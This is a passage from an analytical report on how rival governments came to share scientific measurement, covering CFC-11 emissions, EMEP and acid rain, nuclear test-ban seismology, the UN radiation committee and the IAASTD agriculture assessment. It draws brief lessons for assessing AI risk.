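China did not have to trust the scientists who accused it, because two separate global networks had recorded the slowdown and Chinese officials could test the claim by visiting factories. Chinese experts also worked on the treaty panel's report, with Bo Yao as an author and Jianxin Hu in its advisory group. All this would have made a false alarm difficult to sustain for long.

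Acting on the finding also required little of China politically. China had already accepted the ban and passed laws to enforce it, so those responsible were breaking Chinese law, and the government could support the treaty by acting against them. Enforcement threatened no large legal industry, and legal refrigerant producers even helped pay for it. When governments met in November 2018, they asked every country, not only China, for data on illegal CFC-11, according to *China's alleged illegal production and use of CFC-11 triggers global investigation* (Battesti, 2018). This meant China could cooperate without first admitting fault. By September 2019, Chinese officials were inviting the Environmental Investigation Agency to an event in Shandong on cracking down on illegal production.

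Air samples from inside China now add to the evidence, and some of the results are unfavorable to the government. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*, based on about 12,000 samples from two sites there, put carbon tetrachloride emissions at 7,600 tonnes a year, long after the phase-out of most uses that release it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported falling CFC-12 emissions in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*.

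Good measurements have achieved less with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants. The Gosan station recorded a fall in eastern China's emissions from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023, but global emissions still do not match what governments have promised, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*. HFC-23 comes from legal factories that are supposed to destroy it, so bringing emissions down means challenging what governments and established companies report, which is harder than raiding a hidden workshop. In November 2026 the treaty's members responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

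The CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013 but went undetected until 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *F Gases at the Fenceline* (2023) argues that better-targeted monitoring could have caught them earlier. The November 2026 meeting also discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South. Delegates could not agree on terms for the host countries and took no decision.

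## Acid rain and shared measurement across the Cold War divide

By the 1970s, European governments, many of them in opposing military alliances, were arguing over stations to monitor the air pollution that causes acid rain. Sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil turns to acid in the air and can fall as rain or snow in another country. In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén blamed Europe's rising sulphur emissions for the growing acidity of rain and lakes. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, recall that officials in other countries were sceptical at first and thought of sulphur dioxide as a local problem that taller chimneys would solve.

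Eleven Western European countries then spent several years measuring the pollution together. Their 1977 report found that emissions from elsewhere in Europe measurably affected the air in every country. But the study left out the communist states, some of which burned large amounts of high-sulphur coal.

In November 1979 governments from both blocs, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Its members agreed to exchange data and support a common monitoring programme, but it set no targets for cutting emissions. Separate agreements, called protocols, later set binding cuts.

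### One table for two blocs

The monitoring programme, EMEP, started in 1977. According to Rothschild (2016), it grew out of a Norwegian proposal and was the first concrete collaboration between the communist and capitalist blocs after the Helsinki Accords, the East-West agreement of 1975.

Governments estimated their emissions, and national laboratories measured sulphur in the air and rain. A chemical centre in Norway coordinated the laboratories' methods and checked the quality of their measurements. Modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow combined the emissions estimates with weather records to calculate where the sulphur fell. Scientists could then compare the calculated amounts with the measured ones.

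Hov and Grennfelt (2025) write in *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* that Moscow got one of EMEP's three centres to keep a balance between East and West. Researchers from the three centres met every year in Oslo or Moscow, and the Norwegian chemists visited laboratories in many countries. Each bloc therefore had its own scientists who understood the calculations and could object to them. However, di Primio (1996) points out in *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* that the centres were national laboratories and that EMEP could not independently check what governments reported.

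The centres' most important product was a table of sulphur flows between countries, which scientists nicknamed the “blame matrix”. This invented example has three countries, with amounts in thousands of tonnes of sulphur a year:

| Emitted by | Falls on A | Falls on B | Falls on C | Falls elsewhere | Total emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 400 | 250 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Country B | 60 | 300 | 90 | 150 | 600 |
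| Country C | 5 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Total received | 465 | 565 | 240 | | |

Each row shows where one country's emissions go, and each column shows where one country's deposits come from. Country C receives 240,000 tonnes but produces only 50,000 of them. If it shut down every source at home, its deposits would fall by 21%. A 30% cut by its two neighbours would reduce them by 24%. Norway and Sweden were in a similar position.

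### The map that Moscow withheld

To calculate these flows, the modellers needed to know how much sulphur came from each square of a grid over Europe. The Soviet Union was willing to report its national total but not a map of its emissions, which would have shown foreign armies where its industry was. It also resisted monitoring stations on its territory, according to a New York University press release, *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016).

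Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official involved in the negotiations, describes the solution in *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history written by participants. Soviet scientists had their own model, tested on fallout from nuclear weapons. They offered to run it on the secret map and report only how much sulphur crossed each section of the country's western border. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and agreed that they could compare the results of the two modelling centres. The convention therefore let each country supply either its emissions by grid square or the flows across its borders. Until 1991 the Moscow centre also did the calculations for the Soviet Union's allies.

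Sokolovsky says the United States held a similar position, because it never committed to supplying a map either. But EMEP's models covered Europe, so the Americans had less reason to supply one.

Border flows were enough to fill in the table, but outsiders could not check them properly. Suppose country B in the example keeps its map secret and reports that 300,000 of its 600,000 tonnes leave the country. If most of its power stations are close to the border, the true figure might be 400,000, even though the national total is still 600,000. Other countries' modellers could follow the reported sulphur onward from the border but could not tell which figure was right.

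It is hard to say how much this reduced accuracy, because the other data had faults too. Most countries calculated their emissions by multiplying the amount of fuel burned by the sulphur that a typical tonne releases, rather than measuring them directly, and di Primio puts the uncertainty at 10% or more. Only half of the 20 European members of the first sulphur protocol reported figures for every year from 1980 to 1993, so the modelling centres had to estimate the missing ones. Eastern European governments later revised their early figures the most, so the early results for the East were probably the least reliable.

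Measurements elsewhere in Europe provided a partial check, since sulphur that crosses a border comes down where other countries can detect it. Di Primio found that the models' annual averages agreed reasonably well with measurements, that the agreement improved over time, and that governments accepted the tables as a basis for discussing cuts. Other governments cannot check an AI company's unpublished test results this way.

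### Who had reason to doubt the numbers

The Soviet Union had a good reason to want these flows measured. A Soviet institute had estimated that foreign sources deposited several times as much acid rain on the European part of the country as Soviet sources sent west. It put the annual damage to farming in the western regions at more than $150 million. Accepting a finding that the country was the victim therefore would not show that the Soviet government had much trust in the people who produced it.

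Britain had more reason to object. During the negotiations in 1978, its delegates questioned whether acid rain crossed borders at all. Norway and Sweden replied that several times as much sulphur dioxide fell on them as they emitted, and at the end of the year the first EMEP results supported them. Sokolovsky recalls that this put the British delegation “in a corner”. West German and French delegates then argued that acid rain was not an urgent problem for all of Europe.

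If he is right, the shared data moved the dispute from whether the pollution crossed borders to whether stopping it was worth the money. His account needs some caution, because he was writing 25 years later about a negotiation in which his own side got much of what it wanted. The dispute also split the Eastern bloc. The Soviet Union sided with the Nordic countries, an alliance that *Combatting “Acid Rain”* calls unexpected, while East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia opposed firm commitments to cut emissions.

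### A model that negotiators could run

The first sulphur protocol, signed in 1985, required every member to cut its emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Dieter Jost, a West German negotiator, recalls that a very simple calculation convinced officials in one afternoon and evening at a conference in Munich. The 30% figure had little scientific basis and ignored where the sulphur landed, although a tonne does more harm on thin Scandinavian soils than on soils that can neutralise acid.

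In 1988 governments decided to base the next agreement on critical loads, meaning the largest deposits that an ecosystem can receive without significant harm. They used a computer model called RAINS, built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, to work out who should cut what. Scientific organisations from both blocs, including the American and Soviet academies, had founded the institute in 1972. Clark and colleagues class it as an independent scientific body with close ties to policy.

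RAINS combined four kinds of information:

1. Forecasts of each country's energy use gave its future emissions.
2. EMEP's table of flows showed where those emissions would fall.
3. Maps of critical loads showed which places would receive too much.
4. Estimates of the cost of controls allowed the model to search for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a chosen target.

Suppose that country C in the invented example can tolerate only 200,000 tonnes a year, so its deposits must fall by 40,000. Half of its own emissions land at home, so it could achieve this by cutting 80,000 tonnes. At $900 a tonne, that would cost $72 million. Only a tenth of country A's emissions reach C, so A would have to cut 400,000 tonnes. But if A has old, dirty power stations and can cut emissions for $100 a tonne, this would cost only $40 million, and A and B would also have cleaner air.

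The answer depends heavily on the table of flows. If only a twentieth of A's emissions reached C, and the rest of C's deposits came from elsewhere, A would have to cut 800,000 tonnes at a cost of $80 million. It would then be cheaper for C to act alone. A government facing a large bill therefore had a strong reason to look for mistakes in the model.

The RAINS model let users enter their own energy forecasts for one or more countries and see what changed. A delegation that suspected bias in a forecast could replace it and check whether the result still held. Much of the other information came from governments or from work they had already accepted. The standard energy forecasts drew on official projections, governments had agreed to prepare critical-load maps of their own countries, and their own laboratories supplied EMEP's measurements. Governments also chose the environmental target themselves,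 so using the model did not commit them to a particular one.

A delegate could run RAINS with a different fuel mix in an afternoon, but would have needed specialists to check or challenge its calculations of how sulphur travels. Much of the praise for RAINS comes from people who built it or worked with it. For example, IIASA claims in *The RAINS Model* that the model kept negotiators from getting sidetracked in scientific detail, and that no earlier model had been at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement.

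That agreement was the second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994. It gave each country its own emissions ceiling and set the long-term aim of keeping deposits below critical loads. By May 1995 it had 28 signatories.

### Détente, missiles and cheap gas

Lars Björkbom, a Swedish diplomat who took part in the negotiations, attributes much of this to Cold War politics. In his account, also in *Clearing the Air*, the two blocs wanted to keep talking as détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s, began to fade. Air pollution seemed a harmless subject, and few governments had urgent environmental aims. The 1979 convention set no targets, which supports his view.

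The Soviet decision to back the 30% cut is harder to interpret. When the Nordic countries proposed the cut in 1983, the United States and Britain objected that it had no scientific justification, and Björkbom concedes that they were right. Sokolovsky, who was chairing the meeting, paused it to consult the Soviet Union's allies, and all but one then took a more favourable position. Björkbom thinks they saw a chance to divide NATO by appealing to West Europeans who were protesting against new American missiles. Sokolovsky's explanation is that the Soviet Union was already switching its power stations to natural gas and planned to cut emissions in its European territory by at least 43% by 1993. Both explanations could be true, and neither depends on the Soviet Union having trusted EMEP.

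Later emissions also suggest that many of the cuts were cheap or would have happened anyway. Britain refused to sign the 1985 protocol but still reduced its emissions by 37%. Countries outside the protocol seem to have met the 30% target as a group. Grennfelt and colleagues found that emissions in Eastern Europe did not fall substantially until the communist governments and much of their industry collapsed around 1990. Compliance with the protocol is therefore poor evidence that shared science changed what governments did.

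Damage at home seems to have influenced governments more than the table of flows did. *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* argues that governments responded in direct proportion to the harm their own countries suffered. West Germany opposed strong measures until 1982, when reports of dying forests changed its policy. EMEP had been producing results for about four years by then, so those results cannot explain the timing. The science of forest damage was also less certain than that of sulphur flows, and researchers later had difficulty showing that acid rain was the only cause.

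The prospect of joining the European Union cannot explain the agreements of 1979 and 1985, and the Soviet Union was never a candidate. That prospect may explain more about the former communist states in the 1990s. VanDeveer found that their officials at the time treated acid-rain assessments as a guide to where the big European powers were heading.

The best evidence that shared measurement influenced governments is that the 1994 protocol set different ceilings for different countries. Governments can agree on a uniform cut without knowing who pollutes whom, but they need some shared account of this to justify different ceilings. By 1994, however, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Björkbom reports that Britain had dropped its opposition after defeating the coal miners' union and deregulating its energy industry. EMEP had helped to settle the facts while the two blocs were still rivals,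 but governments used RAINS to divide up the cuts only after that rivalry ended.

EMEP's eastern centre, in Moscow, kept working through the missile dispute of the 1980s. After 2022 the Western economic boycott of Russia forced EMEP to move the centre to Ljubljana, Slovenia.

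## Nuclear tests and radiation, judged by adversaries' scientists together

The United States and the Soviet Union also had their scientists work together on how to detect secret nuclear tests and how radioactive fallout affects people. Both subjects were far more sensitive than acid rain, which did not threaten either superpower's security. The first agreement on test detection broke down within 18 months. A later group with a narrower task designed a monitoring system that rival states still share.

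### An agreement based on one explosion

By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted a reliable way to detect violations before signing, while the Soviet Union wanted to sign first. In 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides work out a monitoring system. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that the matter was political rather than scientific, but soon agreed. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviets saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

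The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Formally, one Western delegation faced four from the Eastern bloc, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* calls it in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reports that the American secretary of state expected the scientists to need no political guidance. The Soviet delegation, however, included a senior diplomat.

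The experts easily agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because a buried explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. The experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake makes it first move down at some of them. To judge how well this would work, they had records of a single underground nuclear test, an American explosion called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT.

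The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The British suggested 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which they thought could identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The conference based its recommendation on the British plan and declared that a “workable and effective control system” was feasible. It did not settle who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of an unexplained tremor.

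### The same data, read along national lines

In October 1958 the United States conducted more underground tests, and the strongest signals were only about 60% as large as its scientists had expected based on Rainier. At a meeting that December, officials agreed that they had to reopen the experts' findings, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The conference's conclusions about five-kiloton explosions now seemed to apply to explosions of about 20 kilotons, although the seismologists admitted that their data were inadequate. The officials decided to show the results to the Soviet delegation before publishing them, to avoid casting doubt on American motives. The chief American negotiator expected the Soviets to be suspicious at first but probably to accept the data.

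Instead, the Soviets refused for months to consider the new data, partly because the American seismographs differed from those the conference had specified. When scientists from both sides met to discuss the results in November and December 1959, they disagreed about the instruments, which stations to count, and how an explosion's yield relates to its seismic magnitude. Each whole step in magnitude means ground motion ten times as large. For a yield of Y kilotons, the Americans calculated magnitude as 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviets as 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

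| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Later formula for Nevada | Later formula for the main Soviet test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so a test with a lower magnitude is harder to pick out. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test, while the final Soviet figure was 3,000. Later formulas reported by Richards and Zavales put a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada about halfway between the two sides' estimates. Explosions at the site the Soviets later developed in Kazakhstan produced stronger signals than either side's formula predicted, which made them easier to detect.

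The American delegation also presented a theory called decoupling, which held that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity might make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. One of the two presenters, Albert Latter, opposed a test ban, and the head of the Soviet delegation demanded to know whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that. But the other presenter, Hans Bethe, was a prominent supporter of arms control and had no obvious reason to invent an obstacle to it. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviets eventually accepted the theory but doubted it would work in practice, whereas Barth reports that they rejected it as speculation.

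Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He saw no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the US government had told its scientists to disagree. The data were sparse enough to support both sides' interpretations. The case suggests that a government may not trust a finding just because its own scientists took part, since in 1959 those scientists gave each government expert reasons to keep the position it already held.

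The scientists also had to discuss what would count as an adequate monitoring system. Richards and Zavales point out that how much uncertainty is acceptable is a political question. The 1959 meeting ended with one annex of agreed recommendations and three setting out the Soviet, British and American views. In 1963 the governments banned tests everywhere except underground.

American caution had rested partly on an overestimate. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was close to zero.

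### Practising on earthquakes

Sweden took up the problem again in the 1970s. After experts met in Geneva in 1973, two researchers at Sweden's defence research institute concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025). In July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system.

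For political reasons the group could work only on seismology, and its work did not commit any government to negotiate a treaty, as its longtime chairman, Dahlman, explains in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2013). Its members had to design a system and did not rule on whether anybody had cheated. Soviet experts missed the first session but soon joined, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

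By 1978 the group had a basic design, with more than 50 stations, a way to exchange data and international centres to process them. Each station would routinely report the time and strength of the signals it detected, and would send full recordings of an event only on request. The group then ran three large trials:

| Trial | Participation | Data | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Times and strengths of signals | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
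| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Full digital recordings as well | The same three, plus Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous digital data from primary stations, and data on request from the others | One, near Washington |

Most of the events in the trials were natural earthquakes, so Soviet and American seismologists could compare methods without accusing each other. With centres in both Moscow and Washington, each superpower could see for itself how the processing worked. The third trial relied on a single centre in the United States, but the Cold War was over by then, and scientists from many countries helped to run it. The organisation that now monitors the test ban took over the centre's software.

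Dahlman gives much of the credit to long mandates and stable leadership, since the group had only two chairmen in 20 years. He was one of them, and Console was a member, so both had reason to think well of it. Although the group showed that governments could monitor a ban, it could not make them want one, and it worked for well over a decade before they began to negotiate the treaty.

### Shared data, separate judgements

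The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a monitoring system that also listens for sound waves in the air and the sea and samples the air for radioactive material. The treaty separates the data from the verdict:

1. Countries own and operate the stations on their territory, under the authority of the organisation's secretariat. Agreed authentication procedures guard against tampering.
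2. A data centre in Vienna processes the measurements by agreed methods. Every member state gets equal access to the raw data and the results.
3. The centre screens out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and publishes a number showing how far each event meets the screening criteria.
4. Any state can ask the centre's experts to analyse a particular event further, or have its own software installed there. The result counts as that state's product, but every other state can see it.
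5. Each state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test, and may also use its own satellites and seismic stations.

A rival state therefore has to trust the measurements, which it can compare with its own, but does not have to accept the secretariat's opinion about who broke the treaty. Governments with few seismologists benefit too, because they receive the standard analyses and can ask for free help with an event that worries them.

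The separation is not complete, because somebody has to choose the screening criteria. A state that suspects a test can also request an on-site inspection. An executive council of 51 states decides whether to send inspectors and later reviews their report. No inspector may come from the requesting state or the inspected state. These inspections are not available yet, because the treaty will enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. Nine of them have not, including the United States and China.

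### North Korea's tests and the accusation against China

The monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. This shows that the system works, but not that a government would accept an unwelcome finding, because North Korea announced the tests itself. A US-funded station array in Norway provides stronger evidence about seismology. According to PRIO, a Norwegian research institute, researchers compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had registered every test.

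On 6 February 2026, an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO (2026) said the same day that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that China denied the accusation. On 17 February, another American official said the explosion occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time with a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

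The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its system had recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. The system can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The organisation said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read only the first could have thought that the stations had recorded nothing. A few months earlier, the CTBTO (2025) had said that its system “can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet”. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 500-tonne threshold, and such exaggerations give a distrustful government a reason to doubt the next statement.

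The accusation also revived the argument about decoupling. The formula for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan gives a yield of only about five tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75, although it is based on much larger explosions and may not hold at this size. A test of hundreds of tonnes, the size mentioned in reports of the accusation, would probably have to be muffled to produce such a weak signal.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). The Energy Department said it wanted to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026).

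Shared data have narrowed this dispute to the question of why the ground shook, because the American account and the monitoring organisation's agree on when it did. Independent scientists have less data to work with, because CTBTO data are freely available only to states that have signed the treaty.

The two governments have also held quiet talks about China's nuclear arsenal, amid American doubts about whether China is complying with the test ban, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Private talks may be more productive than a formal challenge. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* argues that governments build confidence more easily behind the scenes than they resolve concerns in public.

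### The radiation committee

The UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation in December 1955, the year after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The committee began with 15 member states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and has since grown to about 30.

Member governments supply radiation measurements and nominate scientists to represent them. Specialists and a small secretariat draft the reports, and the national delegations discuss them at yearly meetings and agree on the final text. The reports then go to the General Assembly, but diplomats do not approve them line by line as they do the climate panel's summaries. The committee is still less independent than a panel whose members serve in a personal capacity, because its scientists represent their countries.

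The committee finished its first report in 1958, the year of the Conference of Experts. The Soviet delegation wanted it to conclude that nuclear tests should stop immediately, and most of the other members refused. In the final text, the committee listed ending contamination from nuclear tests and avoiding unnecessary medical exposure to radiation among the steps that would benefit human health. It added that decisions about controlling these sources were outside its work. Both sides could accept this because it gave supporters of a ban a scientific argument without telling any government to stop testing.

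The report handled scientific uncertainty similarly. Nobody knew whether very small doses of radiation could cause leukaemia, so the committee calculated the effects of fallout both by assuming that any dose carries some risk and by assuming that doses below a threshold are harmless. Readers could see how much the results depended on the assumption used.

Since then the committee has kept to estimating how much radiation people receive and what it does to them. Other bodies recommend exposure limits, and governments decide on weapons and nuclear power. This narrow scope probably helped keep both superpowers in the committee throughout the Cold War, since the committee did not tell them what to do about their arsenals.

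The committee's influence is harder to judge. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) lists radiation among the fields where progress required a shared scientific understanding. But Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis with pushing both sides towards the 1963 treaty, which ended most of the fallout from their tests.

### How many people did Chernobyl kill?

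The committee's caution became more contentious after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine. In its 2008 report, the committee attributed 28 deaths in the first months to acute radiation sickness. It also counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancer cases by 2005 among people who had been children or teenagers in the affected areas, and attributed a large share of them to contaminated milk. But it declined to estimate how many people exposed to low doses would eventually die of cancer, because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable.

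The Chernobyl Forum, which included the committee, other UN bodies and the three most affected countries, had been willing to give a number. In 2005 it estimated that up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people could eventually die from the radiation.

If a quarter of those 600,000 people would die of cancer anyway, 4,000 more deaths would raise the total of 150,000 by less than 3%. Researchers could easily miss a rise that small. The committee therefore had a good scientific reason not to publish an estimate. Critics feared that readers would take the lack of an estimate to mean there would be no deaths, and some distrusted the committee because many of its member states have nuclear industries. The committee could have reduced the risk of misreading by publishing a wide range based on stated assumptions, as it had for fallout in 1958.

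### Why AI is harder to monitor

Seismic stations abroad can detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions. Outsiders have no comparable signal of what an AI company found when it tested an unreleased model. An AI assessment could therefore separate data from judgement, as the test-ban system does, only for data that companies or governments agreed to share.

Radiation science also moves slowly. The committee can spend years on a report because the harm done by a given dose does not change in the meantime. In AI, the areas of scientific agreement and disagreement change constantly, as Pouget and colleagues write. An assessment that took as long would mostly describe models that companies had already replaced.

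## The agriculture assessment that companies left and three governments did not endorse

The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) addressed a very broad question, whereas the seismologists who prepared the test-ban monitoring system kept rival governments involved partly by sticking to a narrow technical one. Between 2002 and 2008, the IAASTD examined how farming knowledge of every kind, from gene technology to village tradition, could reduce hunger and poverty without ruining the environment. Its organisers gave companies and campaign groups seats on its oversight board. Biotechnology companies left shortly before the assessment ended, and the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully approve the result.

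### Greenpeace and Syngenta on one board

The assessment grew out of an argument about genetically modified (GM) crops. Companies and campaigners had been discussing the science of these crops at the World Bank. In August 2002 the Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began asking governments and other groups whether they wanted an international assessment, according to the World Bank's *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development* (2010), a review by the Bank's own evaluators. Elliott, Trigo and colleagues (2009), in *Independent Evaluation of IAASTD*, report that both companies and campaigners were willing to look for common ground. The recent success of the climate panel suggested a way to find it. Robert Watson, who had chaired that panel, became the assessment's director.

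Governments approved the plan in Nairobi in 2004. As in the climate panel, their delegates would approve the summaries line by line. But they shared oversight with others, through a bureau with two co-chairs and 60 members:

- 30 governments
- 8 international institutions
- 6 companies
- 6 campaign and development groups
- 6 producers' organisations
- 4 consumer groups

Greenpeace and the Pesticide Action Network sat alongside Syngenta, a maker of seeds and pesticides. About 400 experts wrote a global report and five regional ones. The donors included the United States, Canada, Australia and CropLife International, the trade body for pesticide and biotechnology companies.

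*Global Engagements with Global Assessments* (Scoones, 2008) draws on interviews with around 30 people involved in the assessment. "No one trusted anyone else," one co-chair recalled, and one member kept walking out. People disagreed early on about computer models of farming up to 2050, which a team led by a Washington research institute wanted to make central to the assessment. Campaigners said the models' assumptions ruled out alternatives to industrial farming, and some African authors felt that the scenarios were imposed on them. The assessment dropped most of this work, which the Australian government had paid for.

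Scoones notes that the most powerful participants probably did not want this outcome, so the inclusive design had given weaker participants real influence. But it also left the assessment without an agreed way to compare possible futures, and supporters of GM crops relied heavily on what the technology might do later.

### “A most reluctant decision”

The companies withdrew in late 2007, and the news broke in January 2008. FarmingUK's *Biotech companies desert international agriculture project* reports that Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF resigned after a draft highlighted the risks of GM crops. The companies had not all been equally involved, and Labbouz and Treyer (2010) write in *The mobilization of international expertise for global governance in IAASTD* that Syngenta's representative left the bureau, while Monsanto stopped funding the assessment.

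Nature's editorial *Deserting the hungry* (2008) argued that the companies were wrong to leave, and reported that a CropLife spokesman called the withdrawal “a most reluctant decision”. CropLife blamed “the inability of its members to get industry perspectives reflected in the draft reports”. Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist who had helped write the biotechnology text, complained in *New Scientist* of “blatant disregard for the benefits of existing technologies”. She added, “Sadly, social science seems to have taken the place of scientific analysis.” She also objected that organic farming had not faced the same scrutiny as biotechnology.

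Keith's co-authors answered that she had hardly tried to change the text. Hilbeck writes in *The row over the IAASTD report* that she could not recall a single discussion with Keith about it and learned of Keith's objections from the magazine. Industry had agreed to write the first draft of the biotechnology synthesis. Other authors wrote to *Nature Biotechnology* that this draft arrived three weeks late and was mostly excerpts, according to GMWatch's *Nature Biotechnology slammed over IAASTD*. These accounts come from people with their own work to defend. They also don't quite match, since Hilbeck writes that Keith never delivered the promised drafts.

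Hilbeck also argued that the companies disliked the facts. After about 20 years of commercial growing, six countries grew 98% of GM crops, and nearly two-thirds of the total was herbicide-resistant soybeans. Hilbeck thought the assessment had simply judged the technology by its results instead of its promises.

That is a sensible rule for judging the past, but the assessment also claimed to look ahead to 2050, and a technology's record is only part of the evidence about its future. The World Bank evaluators concluded that the assessment had underestimated new technologies over that period. They also found that the evidence in the reports favoured using many approaches to farming, while the overall message was “restrictive, exclusionary”. These findings partly support the companies' complaint. The Bank was not neutral, though, because it had helped to launch the assessment and some campaigners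 had recruited authors who they hoped would criticise the Bank's farm policies.

A less charitable explanation for the withdrawal comes from Global Agriculture's *How the Science Media Failed the IAASTD*, which argues that parties often abandon a negotiation in public because they expect to gain more by discrediting its result. The companies did make their disagreement public. When the report came out in April 2008, CropLife International's *Science and technology are key to growing more food* (2008) repeated the refusal to endorse it. But a company that sincerely thought the draft unfair would probably have done the same, so this conduct cannot show why the companies left.

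### Fifty-eight approvals and three reservations

Delegates met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the summaries. According to IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary*, 58 governments, including Brazil, China, France and India, approved the summary of the synthesis report. Some apparently signed late, since Hilbeck counted 54 acceptances at the meeting and at least four afterwards, and Scoones describes Britain as signing “in the end”.

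Australia, Canada and the United States “did not fully approve” the summary. The statement names them directly below the 58, and an annex gives their reasons in full. All three praised the assessment as a useful or valuable contribution before explaining why they could not endorse it:

| Government | Main reservation about the summary |
|---|---|
| Australia | “cannot agree with all assertions and options in the report” |
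| Canada | Some assertions “require more substantial, balanced and objective analysis” |
| United States | “unable to provide unqualified endorsement of the reports” |

The annex, IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary*, also includes numbered notes on individual passages, several with replacement wording. The United States wanted a sentence saying that opening farm markets to foreign competition “can offer economic benefits”. In its proposed wording, it still conceded that this could worsen poverty and food security in countries without basic institutions, so the disagreement here was fairly narrow. Canada joined it in asking for a sentence on helping poor countries benefit from freer trade. In another summary, the United States objected that two key findings did not give a balanced picture of new technologies, including biotechnology.

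Governments that approved the summary could also add notes. Britain pointed out that “food sovereignty”, a people's right to decide its own farm and food policies, had no international definition. China, unlike the United States, approved the summary, but both countries said in a joint note that one entire section was not “balanced and comprehensive”.

The underlying global report has its own annex, in which Canada criticizes the report more broadly, citing “numerous areas of concern” that include policy suggestions and ambiguities (IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009)). Readers of these documents could see who objected and, for many of the notes, to what. The agriculture assessment was thus more open about disagreement than the climate panel usually is, but the three governments still did not approve it.

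### Where the findings went

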